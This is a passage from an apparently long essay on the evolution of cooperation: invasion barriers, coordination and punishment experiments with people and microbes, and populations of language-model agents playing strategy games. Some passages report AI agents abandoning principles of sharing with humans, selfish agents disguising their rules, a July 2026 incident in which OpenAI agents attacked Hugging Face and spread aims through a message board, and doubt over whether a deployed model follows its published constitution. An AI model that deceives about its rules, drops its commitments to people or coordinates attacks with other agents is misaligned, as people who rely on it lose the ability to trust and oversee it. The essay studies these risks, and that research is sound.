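- p_L ≥ p_E ≥ 1/2, and
- p_L ≥ 1/(2−s).

When followers make up a share p of the population, those that trade only with their own kind find partners at a rate p, while selfish farms find them at a rate 1−p. Enforcing therefore slows followers no more than it slows selfish farms once p is at least one-half. Sharing reduces the followers' expansion rate to (1−s)p at worst, which is still at least 1−p if p is at least 1/(2−s), or two-thirds when s is 0.5. With these thresholds, pragmatic farms never expand more slowly than selfish ones.

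The proof guarantees at least half, but the figure can be much higher. The table uses ten farms, s = 0.5 and the thresholds from Chassang's numerical example, which are 0.5 for enforcing, 0.85 for starting to share and 0.95 for sharing in full.

| | Norm enforcer | Pragmatic norm enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one selfish farm takes over | 2.6% | 0.15% |
| Chance that one follower takes over a selfish population | 0.005% | 14% |
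| Long-run share of time | 0.2% | 99% |

Pragmatic farms spread through a selfish population by drift until they make up half of it, and by selection after that. Humans get nothing until p reaches 0.85, so pragmatic farms give up sharing in bad times in order to survive until sharing is viable again. Chassang also computed the long-run outcome for 30 farms when a third type, which shares but does not enforce, is included. Norm enforcement again had little weight at low mutation rates, while pragmatic enforcement kept much more weight.

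### Constitutions that language models rewrite

Chassang then gave real constitutions to language-model agents. Each simulation had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, with OpenAI's gpt-6-luna making every decision. The farms also had to learn which seeds gave good yields. The constitution was their only memory, so practical notes and principles had to share its ten places. Each round, forty farms died and new ones replaced them.

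Constitutions changed in two ways. In each round, every farm had a 25 percent chance that the model would rewrite one randomly chosen place from scratch, using only that farm's latest results. Every farm then revised its whole constitution to add what it had learned.

All 100 farms started with the same constitution. The altruist version instructed them to return at least half their beer to humans and avoid rotten seeds. The altruistic enforcer version added a rule against trading with partners that did not commit to returning at least 40 percent. The norm enforcer version also required trading partners to be selective about their own partners, "including a rule like this one".

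The pragmatic version was more lenient than the theoretical one. Its farms returned 50 percent after trading with a partner committed to sharing and 30 percent otherwise. They learned what share of all beer had gone to humans in the previous round. If it was below 40 percent, they required only that partners return something. Chassang ran each constitution ten times with matching random seeds.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Beer produced | Trades completed |
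|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Harvests were almost identical under all four constitutions, so the differences in production come from refused trades. Norm enforcers made 23 percent less beer than altruists. They sent humans a larger share of a smaller total, which left humans only 2 percent better off than under simple enforcement, and that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.86). Pragmatic enforcers refused about as many trades as norm enforcers but sent humans about a quarter more beer. The p-values for comparing them with each of the other two enforcing constitutions were around 0.05.

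Sharing declined under every constitution. By rounds 80 to 100, farms that had started as altruists, enforcers or norm enforcers were sending only about 6 percent of their beer to humans. The pragmatic populations always shared more than the others, but their sharing also kept falling. Principles usually faded gradually, becoming weaker or conditional or being replaced by notes about seeds. Farms kept refusing trades even after most of the sharing had stopped, so enforcement continued to waste output although there was little cooperation left to protect.

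Other models gave a similar ranking. In ten runs with the smaller Qwen3-8B, the four shares were 16.9, 25.2, 27.1 and 34.4 percent. Chassang also ran gpt-5-mini twice, each time with a different way of choosing which principle to rewrite. Pragmatic enforcement came first both times, but norm enforcement did worse than simple enforcement in one run. The evidence that pragmatic enforcement helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that the recursive clause does.

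The constitutions also differ in how many of their principles mention humans: one in the altruist version, two in each of the simpler enforcing versions and three in the pragmatic version. Repeating its purpose may help a constitution survive rewriting, even if nobody refuses a trade. A run that repeated the sharing rule three times without any trading rule would show how much of the improvement comes from enforcement.

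### Drift, disguise and self-sufficiency

Chassang suggests that symmetric mutation is too optimistic an assumption, because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it. In theory, unequal mutation rates alone would not defeat the pragmatic rule. If farms lose the rule 100 times as often as they regain it, its long-run share falls from 99 to 49 percent in the example with ten farms, but stays above 99 percent with 20 farms.

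The theory also assumes that mutations are rare, but in the simulation they were not. Each of the ten places in a constitution had a 2.5 percent chance of being completely rewritten in each round. Without selection, about 8 percent of lineages would still have their original sharing rule after 100 rounds, not counting those in which a later rewrite restored it. When s is 0.5, the formula for norm enforcers gives a single selfish farm among 100 a chance of about 4 in 10¹⁸ of taking over. Constant rewriting is therefore a more likely cause of the collapse than the rare takeovers in the theory, and protecting the text of the sharing rule might help more than a better trading rule.

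Chassang considers the visibility of constitutions the most important of his strong assumptions. Suppose a selfish farm passes as a norm enforcer in a share q of its meetings. Among norm enforcers, it expands at rate q while they expand at rate 1−s, so it can invade if q is greater than 1−s. This threshold is lower when the rule requires farms to give more to humans. With s = 0.5, the invasion barrier falls from 33 to 22 percent when q is 25 percent, and to zero when q is 50 percent.

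Agents can also misread honest partners. Glass observes that language models cope with paraphrases that would defeat a comparison of code, but sometimes misjudge a cooperative strategy. In his game with a stake of 60, losing another player's share through such a mistake reduces a player's payoff about five times as much as giving a share away. Chassang gave Qwen3-8B and gpt-5-mini summaries of other farms' constitutions because the models had trouble interpreting the originals. His paper is inconsistent about whether gpt-6-luna saw summaries or the full text.

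Outside a simulation, an agent's published constitution may not be the one that governs its decisions. Chassang notes that Anthropic publishes a detailed constitution for its model Claude, but that checking whether Claude applies it to every important decision is harder and could expose trade secrets. He suggests judging partners by their choices instead. That would work for sharing, which happens every round, but partners can only show that they are willing to refuse selfish partners when they meet one. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) describes a possible remedy, in which players pay into a central enforcement fund before the game starts. This identifies anyone who does not pay as a second-order free rider, even if there are no defectors to punish.

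Principles may also spread without farms being won or lost. Chassang compares his model with the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and finds no sign that the agents made full copies of themselves. The agents spread methods and aims through a shared message board. Refusing to trade with a selfish farm limits how fast it multiplies, but does not stop other farms from reading and adopting its ideas.

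Finally, exclusion does not work against a farm that does not need partners. If a farm could produce alone a fraction a of what it produces by trading, a lone selfish farm among norm enforcers would expand at rate a and could invade whenever a exceeded 1−s. With s = 0.5, it could invade if it were more than half as productive alone. Chassang therefore limits his argument to economies where production remains largely decentralised. He adds that this condition could still hold if a few companies supplied most of the language models, as long as the agents using the models still had to trade with each other.

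## Checking the predictions against experiments with people and microbes

Experimenters can set the payoffs of a game by paying people according to a table, but they can't stop people from thinking ahead, unlike the players in most of the models, who only copy others or respond to past choices. Microbes are closer to those players because a strain that does better leaves more cells, but experimenters can't set payoffs for microbes as precisely as they can for people.

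### When one person can spoil the result

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known experiment on coordination. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking. Each student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own effort. If everyone chose 7, they each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, they each earned $0.70. Both outcomes are equilibria. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

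Choosing 7 instead of 1 costs 60 cents and brings in $1.20 if everyone else chooses 7. The cost is half the benefit, so the earlier formula for groups that need every member puts the tipping point at 50 percent in pairs and about 95 percent in groups of 15. High effort should therefore collapse in the large groups, as it did in the experiment. Crawford (1991) reports in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* that first choices varied widely, but by the tenth round 72 percent of the students were choosing the lowest effort.

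Some of the same groups then played with the cost of effort removed, and by the fifth round 96 percent of the students chose the highest effort. When the cost was restored, 84 percent chose the lowest effort within five rounds. This was the experiment's closest test of an established cooperative group, and the groups' recent success did not keep effort high. However, the students had already seen high effort fail at those payoffs, so they may have expected it to fail again.

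In fixed pairs, 90 percent of the students reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, choices drifted without a clear trend. This may be because the invasion barrier between efforts 7 and 1 is exactly one-half in pairs, so risk dominance favours neither effort. A fixed partner also gives a student a reason to choose a high effort now, to encourage the partner to do the same later.

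Van Huyck and colleagues ran another experiment, mostly in groups of nine, in which payoffs depended on the group's median effort. If all nine choose 7, four of them can drop to 1 without changing the median. Nearly every group settled on its first-round median. This high barrier protected whatever outcome a group started with, even a mediocre one.

Crawford shows that evolutionary stability predicts the difference between large groups and pairs. If everyone in a large group chooses 7 and one person drops to 6, he earns $1.20, 10 cents less than before, while the others earn $1.10. Because he now earns more than everyone else, a rule that favours the more successful strategy spreads the lower effort. Crawford thinks the students learned what to expect from each other and understood the risk of relying on so many people, rather than literally evolving.

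In *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) repeated the minimum-effort game with groups of nine, for which the tipping point is about 92 percent. Around 80 percent of participants chose 7 in the first round. If each person chooses 7 with that probability, the chance that all eight other members of their group do too is only 17 percent. In three of the four groups, one participant chose 1 straight away, and effort then fell quickly.

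These low-effort players were cautious, not exploitative. Someone who chooses 1 earns $0.70 whatever the others do, like the hare hunter in Skyrms's game.

### Does the barrier predict what people do?

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) collects data on 970 people from eight experiments with two-player stag hunts. Its measure of how well cooperation withstands uncertainty equals cooperation's invasion barrier. Adding a constant to all four payoffs or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change the incentives, and one of the games, rescaled this way, is exactly the stag hunt used as the running example. The table compares it with three others, also rescaled.

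| Game | Barrier | Cooperation in period 1 | Cooperation in period 8 | Range across sessions in period 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running stag hunt | 25% | 47% | 20% | 0–50% |
| Skyrms's stag hunt | 25% | 60% | 56% | 0–100% |
| Skyrms's game with S raised to 2 | 50% | 69% | 90% | 70–100% |
| Skyrms's game with S raised to 2 and T lowered to 2 | 67% | 91% | 96% | 92–100% |

Cooperation was more common when the barrier was higher, and the difference grew with experience. But groups playing Skyrms's game ended up anywhere from no cooperation to full cooperation. The running stag hunt has the same barrier as Skyrms's game, yet people cooperated much less in it. This may be because defectors gain from a partner's cooperation in the running game but not in Skyrms's. That explanation is tentative, since the running game's figures come from only four sessions of ten people.

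Dal Bó and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which people played 16 stag hunts at once for 15 periods. R was 90 and P was 60 in every game, while T and S varied. Risk dominance predicted behavior in individual games poorly. With T = 45 and S = 20, cooperation is risk-dominant, but only 40 percent of players cooperated in the last period. With T = 85 and S = 40, the barrier is only 20 percent, yet half of the players cooperated.

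Cooperation also depended on whether people were playing other games. When participants played the game with T = 65 and S = 20 alongside the other 15 games, 20 percent cooperated in the last period. Among participants who played only this game, cooperation rose with experience to high levels, even though it was not risk-dominant. Attitudes to risk don't seem to explain the results, because a payment method designed to make people indifferent to risk produced almost the same behaviour.

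The barrier also doesn't measure how much a player loses by making the wrong choice. In *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001) compared three games that all had a barrier of 20 percent, with R = 45 and S = 0.

| T | P | Advantage of defecting if half of partners cooperate | Cooperation in period 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
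| 42 | 12 | 4.5 | 71% |
| 40 | 20 | 7.5 | 55% |
| 35 | 40 | 15 | 31% |

The cooperation rates are from Dal Bó and colleagues' collection, and the first includes a later experiment with equivalent payoffs. People defected more when they stood to lose more by cooperating at the wrong time. But defecting also looks much safer in the last game than in the first, because a defector's payoff varies by only 5 points instead of 30, while a cooperator's ranges from 0 to 45 in all three games. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* reports an experiment that separated this difference in relative riskiness from the difference in losses. Relative riskiness strongly affected how often people cooperated, but the size of the loss from a wrong choice did not. A larger loss made people respond more closely to what their partners had been doing, as Battalio and colleagues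 had also found.

None of these experiments tests stochastic stability, because the stag hunt sessions lasted only 8 to 75 periods. Sessions that short can show which equilibrium a new group reaches, but little about how long it would stay there.

The experiments also leave open which learning rule the models should use, which matters because the rule can affect the long-run outcome of a stag hunt. Golman and Page cite Cheung and Friedman (1998), who found that best replies to beliefs described laboratory behaviour better than the replicator equation did. In other studies, researchers could barely distinguish between such rules. Outside the laboratory, new practices usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, which suggests that people copy each other. Experiments that don't show people what others earned give them little chance to copy success.

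### Promises before play

Theory suggested that cheap talk should help in a stag hunt, but Aumann doubted that a promise could create trust if a player who planned to defect would make it too. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, tested communication in a game with R = 1,000, S = 0 and T = P = 800. No pairs reached the efficient outcome without messages, compared with 90 percent when both players sent one. When only one player sent a message, 53 percent of pairs reached it according to Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, but *Coordination with Communication under Oath* gives the figure as 65 percent.

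A defector in that game has no reason to lie, because he gets 800 whatever his partner does. Clark, Kay and Sefton changed T to 900 and P to 700, so that defectors did gain from a partner's cooperation. As Charness recounts, both players could send messages and 81 percent of the messages promised cooperation, but people cooperated only 42 percent of the time, though this was well above the 19 percent without messages. Even when both had promised, they cooperated only half the time, compared with 96 percent when the same researchers repeated Cooper and colleagues' game.

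Promises were much more effective in Charness's own experiment. He set R = 90, T = 80 and P = 70, with S at 50, 10 or 0, and let one player send a message. With messages, pairs reached the efficient outcome 86 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent without them, and lowering S made almost no difference. It isn't clear why one-way messages worked so well here when two-way messages worked badly in the experiment by Clark and colleagues.

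The credibility of a promise seems to depend on whether the sender makes it before or after choosing an action. When senders had to choose their action before writing the message, and receivers knew this, senders kept promises to cooperate only about half the time, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from those without messages. Changing the order did not change the payoffs, so a theory based only on payoffs is incomplete here.

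Charness also tried one-way messages in a prisoner's dilemma (T = 120, R = 90, P = 70, S = 10). Senders promised 80 percent of the time that they would cooperate, but 90 percent of all choices were defections. This fits the theory well. Promises may work when keeping them is the best reply to being believed, and they fail when breaking them gives a higher payoff.

In larger groups, messages help but don't guarantee success. Blume and Ortmann let all nine players announce an effort before each round of the minimum-effort game. At the end, most players chose 7 in six of the eight groups with messages, compared with none of the four groups without them. In the other two groups with messages, many players announced 7 and then chose less, much like the mimics in green hats, and one of these groups fell to the lowest effort.

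About half the players in the sessions with messages changed their message at least once. Blume and Ortmann suggest that some were trying a new signal, hoping for a better outcome, as in a secret handshake. They recorded messages and choices but did not ask players for their full strategies, so the evidence is only suggestive.

### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

Retaliation makes cooperation an equilibrium once the continuation probability δ is high enough, but people may still not choose it. Dal Bó and Fréchette studied this experimentally in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011). The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25, S = 12 and R = 32, 40 or 48, and δ was 1/2 or 3/4. Participants played many repeated games with changing partners, so they had time to learn.

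With R = 32 and δ = 1/2, cooperation is not an equilibrium, and it fell to low levels as people gained experience. With R = 40, it is an equilibrium at both values of δ, but it became common only when δ was 3/4. The barrier protecting tit for tat against constant defection is 73 percent in that case and 28 percent when δ is 1/2. With R = 48 and δ = 1/2, the barrier is 62 percent, so tit for tat is risk dominant, but cooperation still did not reach the levels seen in the longer games.

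*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) reviewed the wider literature and found that cooperation is more likely when it can be an equilibrium. Dal Bó and colleagues' summary of data from fifteen articles shows that when the barrier is below one-half, first-round cooperation is low and hardly depends on the barrier's exact size. Above one-half, cooperation increases with the barrier. Being an equilibrium therefore appears to be necessary but not sufficient for lasting cooperation, and risk dominance is a better first test.

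People cooperated under looser conditions in single-round stag hunts played one at a time, where they often cooperated with a barrier below one-half. Dal Bó and colleagues tested whether this was because repeated games are harder to think about. They complicated the stag hunt by giving players five actions instead of two, but people behaved much as before.

Experiments with a known final round contradict the theory more directly, because the theory predicts defection from the start whatever the payoffs. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) found that the payoffs and the length of the game significantly affected initial cooperation, and that the barrier explained an important part of this effect. People seem to treat even a game with a fixed end partly as a stag hunt.

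These results concern people who arrive without a shared custom, so they provide little evidence about indirect invasion by way of unconditional cooperators. To test for such invasion, an experimenter would need to maintain a cooperative population for a long time, record what people would do if someone defected, and then introduce defectors.

### Punishment and who receives it

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published the standard experiment on costly punishment in 2000. Each member of a group of four received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. Every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each member, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens and the group as a whole gained 0.6. Without punishment, contributions fell over ten rounds. When members could pay to reduce each other's earnings after seeing the contributions, contributions rose almost to the maximum in groups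 that kept the same members, and rose less in groups whose members changed every round.

Players who care only about their own earnings would leave punishment to others, especially if they won't meet the same people again. Many participants punished anyway. Their willingness to punish can explain why punishment works in the laboratory, but not how that willingness survives competition from second-order free riders. Ten rounds are too few for punishers' lower earnings to make them rarer.

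The earlier models also assumed that punishers aim at defectors. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar experiment in 16 cities around the world and reported in 2008 that people in some of them heavily punished high contributors as well. In several of these cities, letting people punish did little to raise contributions. The payoff rules were the same everywhere, so a model of enforcement also needs evidence about whom people in a particular population punish.

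Short sessions can also mislead in the other direction, by understating the benefit of punishment. Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds in 2008. In the short game, the losses from punishment outweighed the gains from cooperation. In the long one, groups that could punish earned more than groups that could not, because they rarely needed to punish once cooperation was established.

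### Letting cheats into a population of microbes

Biologists can put a known cheat into a population and count its descendants, which is much closer to the invasion the theory describes. Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling did this in 2004 with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. When iron is scarce, its cells release siderophores, molecules that bind iron so that cells can absorb it. Making siderophores takes resources, but neighbouring cells can use them even if they make none.

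Producers grew better than non-producers when each strain grew alone, but non-producers gained ground when the two grew together. Griffin and colleagues then varied how the bacteria met by starting each culture from either one strain or a mixture. They varied how the bacteria competed by letting cultures supply founders for the next round either according to their growth or in equal numbers. Producers did best when they grew with other producers and when productive cultures supplied more founders. They lost much of that advantage when every culture supplied the same number. The experiment supports the predictions that assortment helps cooperators and that local competition can cancel this benefit.

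Under other conditions, neither type drives out the other. In 2009, Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden studied yeast that feeds on sucrose. Producer cells make an enzyme that breaks sucrose into simpler sugars, but about 99 percent of these sugars drift away to other cells. The researchers mixed producers with a strain that lacked the enzyme and repeatedly transferred the cultures to fresh food. The cultures moved towards the same mixture of the two types whether producers began as a small minority or a large majority.

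Two features of the yeast produce this snowdrift pattern. A producer keeps about 1 percent of the sugar it releases, and extra sugar speeds up growth less as sugar becomes more plentiful. A cheat surrounded by producers therefore gets nearly all the sugar it can use without making the enzyme. When most of the yeast are cheats, the 1 percent a producer keeps helps its growth more than making the enzyme hurts it. The researchers could also change the outcome by adding glucose or by making enzyme production slow growth more, and under some conditions cheats took over.

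These results match the replicator equation more closely than those of any of the human experiments, partly because growth itself is the payoff. But the researchers chose the two strains and ran the cultures for only days, so the experiments test resistance to one particular invader rather than to whatever new mutants might arise.

A stable mixture of producers and cheats can also be vulnerable to a change in conditions. In 2013, Alvaro Sanchez and Gore found that yeast populations containing cheats reached nearly the same size as populations of producers alone, but were less likely to survive when conditions suddenly worsened. The ESS test assumes fixed conditions, so it would not reveal this difference.

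Even yeast doesn't always follow a fixed strategy. Ordinary producers make much less of the enzyme when glucose is already plentiful, so a producer surrounded by other producers partly stops cooperating. Gore and colleagues called this facultative cheating, and it requires no foresight. Because a producer's enzyme output varies, counting producers and non-producers is not enough to measure cooperation.

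## Measuring invasion in populations of language-model agents

Researchers can copy a language model's strategy exactly and replay it thousands of times, so populations of AI agents are easier to experiment on than people or microbes. Most studies follow the same four steps.

1. A researcher prompts a model to write strategies for a game, or to choose each move as the game goes on. The results apply to agents in use only if those agents would behave in the same way.
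2. The strategies play each other many times. The researcher decides how long each match lasts and how often players make mistakes.
3. The researcher averages the results into a payoff table for a few types of agent. Strategies of the same type may differ greatly, and the average hides this.
4. A selection process makes types with higher payoffs more common. This assumes that people keep or copy an agent because of its success in the game.

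Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early experiment of this kind with twelve agents. In each round, half the agents could give away some of their resources, and the recipients got twice what the donors gave up. After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new ones wrote their strategies after reading those of the survivors. Over ten generations, societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did best, followed by those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Results also varied between runs with the same model.

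### One payoff table worked by hand

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote 25 strategies of each type, and ChatGPT-4o turned them all into code. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The cooperative and neutral strategies behaved almost identically, mostly like tit for tat, while the aggressive ones usually began by defecting.

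With the simplest prompt, ChatGPT-4o's strategies earned these averages per round:

| One agent's average payoff | The other is cooperative | The other is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 3.00 | 1.55 |
| Aggressive | 2.09 | 1.81 |

This is a stag hunt. Aggressive agents are exploitative because they earn 0.28 more against a cooperative partner than against an aggressive one, and they cut the cooperative partner's payoff by almost half. But they earn 0.91 less against cooperative agents than cooperative agents do, while a cooperative agent earns only 0.26 less against aggressive agents than an aggressive agent does. Cooperation's invasion barrier is therefore 0.91/(0.91 + 0.26), or 78 percent.

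Willis and colleagues then ran a Moran process with twelve agents, using each agent's total payoff as its fitness (w = 1 in the earlier formula). There was no mutation, so each run ended when only one type was left. Because the population is so small and no agent plays itself, the tipping point is at 8.3 aggressive agents.

One of their starting populations was very close to this point, with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents. Using the full payoff table, the starting average payoffs are 1.943 for aggressive agents, 1.944 for cooperative agents and 1.943 for neutral agents. Aggressive agents took over in 66 of 100 runs, about the two-thirds expected by chance alone, and Willis and colleagues concluded that they had neither an advantage nor a disadvantage there. If neutral agents are counted as cooperative, the fixation formula gives 58 percent, because the advantage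 cooperative agents have when aggressive agents are few is much larger than any advantage aggressive agents ever have. A hundred runs are too few to distinguish 58 percent from two-thirds.

Starting with eight aggressive agents tests which basin of attraction a mixed population is in, not whether cooperation can resist a rare invader. By the same formula, a single aggressive agent among eleven cooperative ones has a 2.8 percent chance of taking over, well below the 8.3 percent for a newcomer with no advantage. A single cooperative agent among eleven aggressive ones has an 8.6 percent chance. If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, this population would spend about three-quarters of its time cooperating.

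### Newer models, mistakes and aggressive majorities

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using the same three prompts as Willis and colleagues. "Default" described the game directly, "Prose" disguised it as a real situation such as a trade negotiation, and "Refine" had the model criticise and rewrite its first strategy. For each of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, he ran the Moran process 500 times under each of four conditions. In two of those conditions, each player's move had a 10 percent chance of being reversed by mistake.

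| Aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents at the start | Mistakes | Aggressive takeovers expected by chance | Aggressive takeovers, range across combinations | Combinations in which aggression was the most frequent outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | None | 33% | 2–27% | 0 of 12 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 10% | 33% | 14–40% | 3 of 12 |
| 8, 2, 2 | None | 67% | 12–65% | 7 of 12 |
| 8, 2, 2 | 10% | 67% | 52–77% | 12 of 12 |

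In the first condition, cooperation was the most frequent outcome in ten of the twelve combinations, but in four of those ten it beat neutrality by no more than two percentage points, which could easily be chance. Neutral agents also cooperate almost as much. The better evidence for cooperation is that aggression always took over less often than chance alone would predict.

Mistakes made aggressive takeovers more common in every combination. Willis and colleagues suggest that mistakes hide aggression, because a player can't be sure whether a defection was deliberate. But mistakes also weaken selection. In ChatGPT-4o's table, they reduce the difference between cooperative and aggressive agents' payoffs against cooperative agents from 0.91 to 0.45. The outcome then depends more on chance, which moves it towards the starting shares. In the last condition, aggression exceeded its starting share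 in only three combinations, all with Gemini models. (Zúñiga Bolívar reports two in his text but three in his table.) Mistakes may therefore have removed much of cooperation's advantage without giving aggression much of an advantage.

For the case without mistakes, the fixation formula reproduces the results fairly well from the payoffs alone. The figures below are for the Default prompt and again count neutral agents as cooperative.

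| Model | Aggressive takeovers from 4 of 12, calculated | Simulated | Aggressive takeovers from 8 of 12, calculated | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 18% | 14% | 58% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 2% | 13% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 2% | 26% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 14% | 42% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1% | 2% | 20% | 22% |

With the four newer models, cooperative agents earn more than aggressive ones even against aggressive opponents, so cooperation keeps its advantage however common aggression becomes. Aggressive agents can take over only by chance. The simulations add little to what the payoff tables already imply, so the conclusions are only as reliable as the strategies used to produce those tables.

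### Groups of 4 and 64

Those matches were all between two agents. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied three group games, each lasting 20 rounds. In the public goods game, the group's contributions double and all members share them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone gets 2 if at least half the members give up 1 each. In the shared resource game, players harvest a stock that recovers only if enough of them hold back.

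Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 "Collective" and 512 "Selfish" strategies for every game. A simulated population of 512 users then chose among the models and the two attitudes. In each generation, users played four games in random groups and compared their payoff with another user's. They were more likely to copy the other user's model and attitude if that user had done better, and they occasionally switched at random. The table gives averages at the end of 2,000 generations, with welfare measured from the lowest possible total payoff (0 percent) to the highest (100 percent).

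| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Selection favoured Selfish users in large groups in all three games. It also worked against Collective users in groups of four in the first two games, since random switching alone would keep the two attitudes equally common. The 23 percent in the collective risk game is about what a group of 64 gets if nobody ever contributes (24 percent). A group gets the lowest possible score in that game when it falls one contributor short.

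The labels are an imperfect guide to behaviour. In the shared resource game with groups of four, 41 percent of users had Selfish strategies from Gemini, yet welfare was 91 percent.

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups help because some consist entirely of Collective users and do very well. That can't be the whole explanation, because random grouping gives both kinds of user nearly the same mix of partners. In a four-player public goods game, a player who contributes regardless of what the others do loses 0.5 a round by doing so. Small groups must therefore help partly because many strategies respond to how many others cooperated, and one player's cooperation can influence three partners but is hardly noticeable to 63.

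The net loss from contributing also changes with group size. In groups of 64, a contributor gets back only 1/32 of its contribution and loses 0.97. The comparison therefore combines the effect of a larger group with that of a stronger incentive not to contribute. Multiplying contributions by 32 in the large groups would keep the loss at 0.5 and help separate the two effects.

The collective risk game is difficult for cooperators even in small groups. The cost of contributing is half the benefit, so in a single round a player gains by contributing only if the chance that their contribution is decisive is above one-half. With random partners, that chance is never more than 44 percent in groups of four or about 10 percent in groups of 64. Groups of four still did much better than if nobody had contributed, which suggests that repetition helped.

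Willis and colleagues also varied the strength of selection and the number of games per generation. Stronger selection generally reduced the share of Collective users, while the number of games made little difference. Large groups still had a greater risk of bad outcomes.

### Remembered strategies and sensitive prompts

The models' training data almost certainly included texts about the prisoner's dilemma and tit for tat. In the 2025 experiment, both models wrote strategies from game theory even when the prompt described a real situation without the theory's terms. Their cooperation may therefore partly reflect what people have written about this game.

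Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, argue that models do reason about their choices. They ran evolutionary tournaments between models and classic strategies, and collected nearly 32,000 explanations in which the models discussed how long the game might last and what the opponent would probably do. They found that this reasoning affected the models' decisions. But a model could reason in this way while relying on remembered advice about when tit for tat works. Whether it relies on such advice hardly matters if the dilemma is familiar, but matters more if the agent has to notice by itself that a situation is a dilemma.

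A model can identify the better choice and still not make it. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five models in a game where six players each have 40 units and can contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, everyone may lose what they kept. Several models could tell which of two plans paid more at different levels of risk, but their contributions hardly changed with the risk. Four of the five contributed even when there was no risk.

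Small changes to a prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies took over in 12 percent of runs with the Default prompt and 59 percent with Refine, when runs started with eight aggressive agents and had no mistakes. Willis and colleagues used four synonyms for each attitude in the 2026 group games. For all three models in the shared resource game, strategies written for the word "collective" were closer to the Selfish strategies than to the other Collective ones. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that language models cooperated more as payoffs grew, whereas larger payoffs increased defection in the evolutionary model it used for comparison.

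Converting strategies into code is another source of error. Zúñiga Bolívar had each provider's model convert its own strategies, so differences between providers may partly reflect coding ability. His later study, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), used a single converter for models from four Chinese companies. Cooperation was the most frequent outcome in six of twelve combinations with that converter, but in nine of twelve with another. Aggression still took over in only 1 to 9 percent of balanced runs with the Default prompt.

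### From prompts to deployed systems

In the two-player studies, the invaders come from a fixed set of strategies that a model wrote before seeing the residents. The model's instructions were to be aggressive rather than to earn as much as possible. With the Refine and Prose prompts, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive agents earned less than its cooperative ones against every type of opponent, so a selfish user would have chosen the cooperative instruction. These invaders' failure is weak evidence that cooperation could resist a program written to exploit it, such as one that reads its opponent's code.

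Averaging can also hide a dangerous invader. In each match, an agent used a random strategy from the 25 of its type, and selection acted on types, not individual strategies. Suppose one of ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 3.1 against cooperative agents and the other 24 averaged 2.05. The type's average would be only 2.09, so cooperation would look safe in the table. But a user who found the high-earning strategy could keep using it, and others could copy it.

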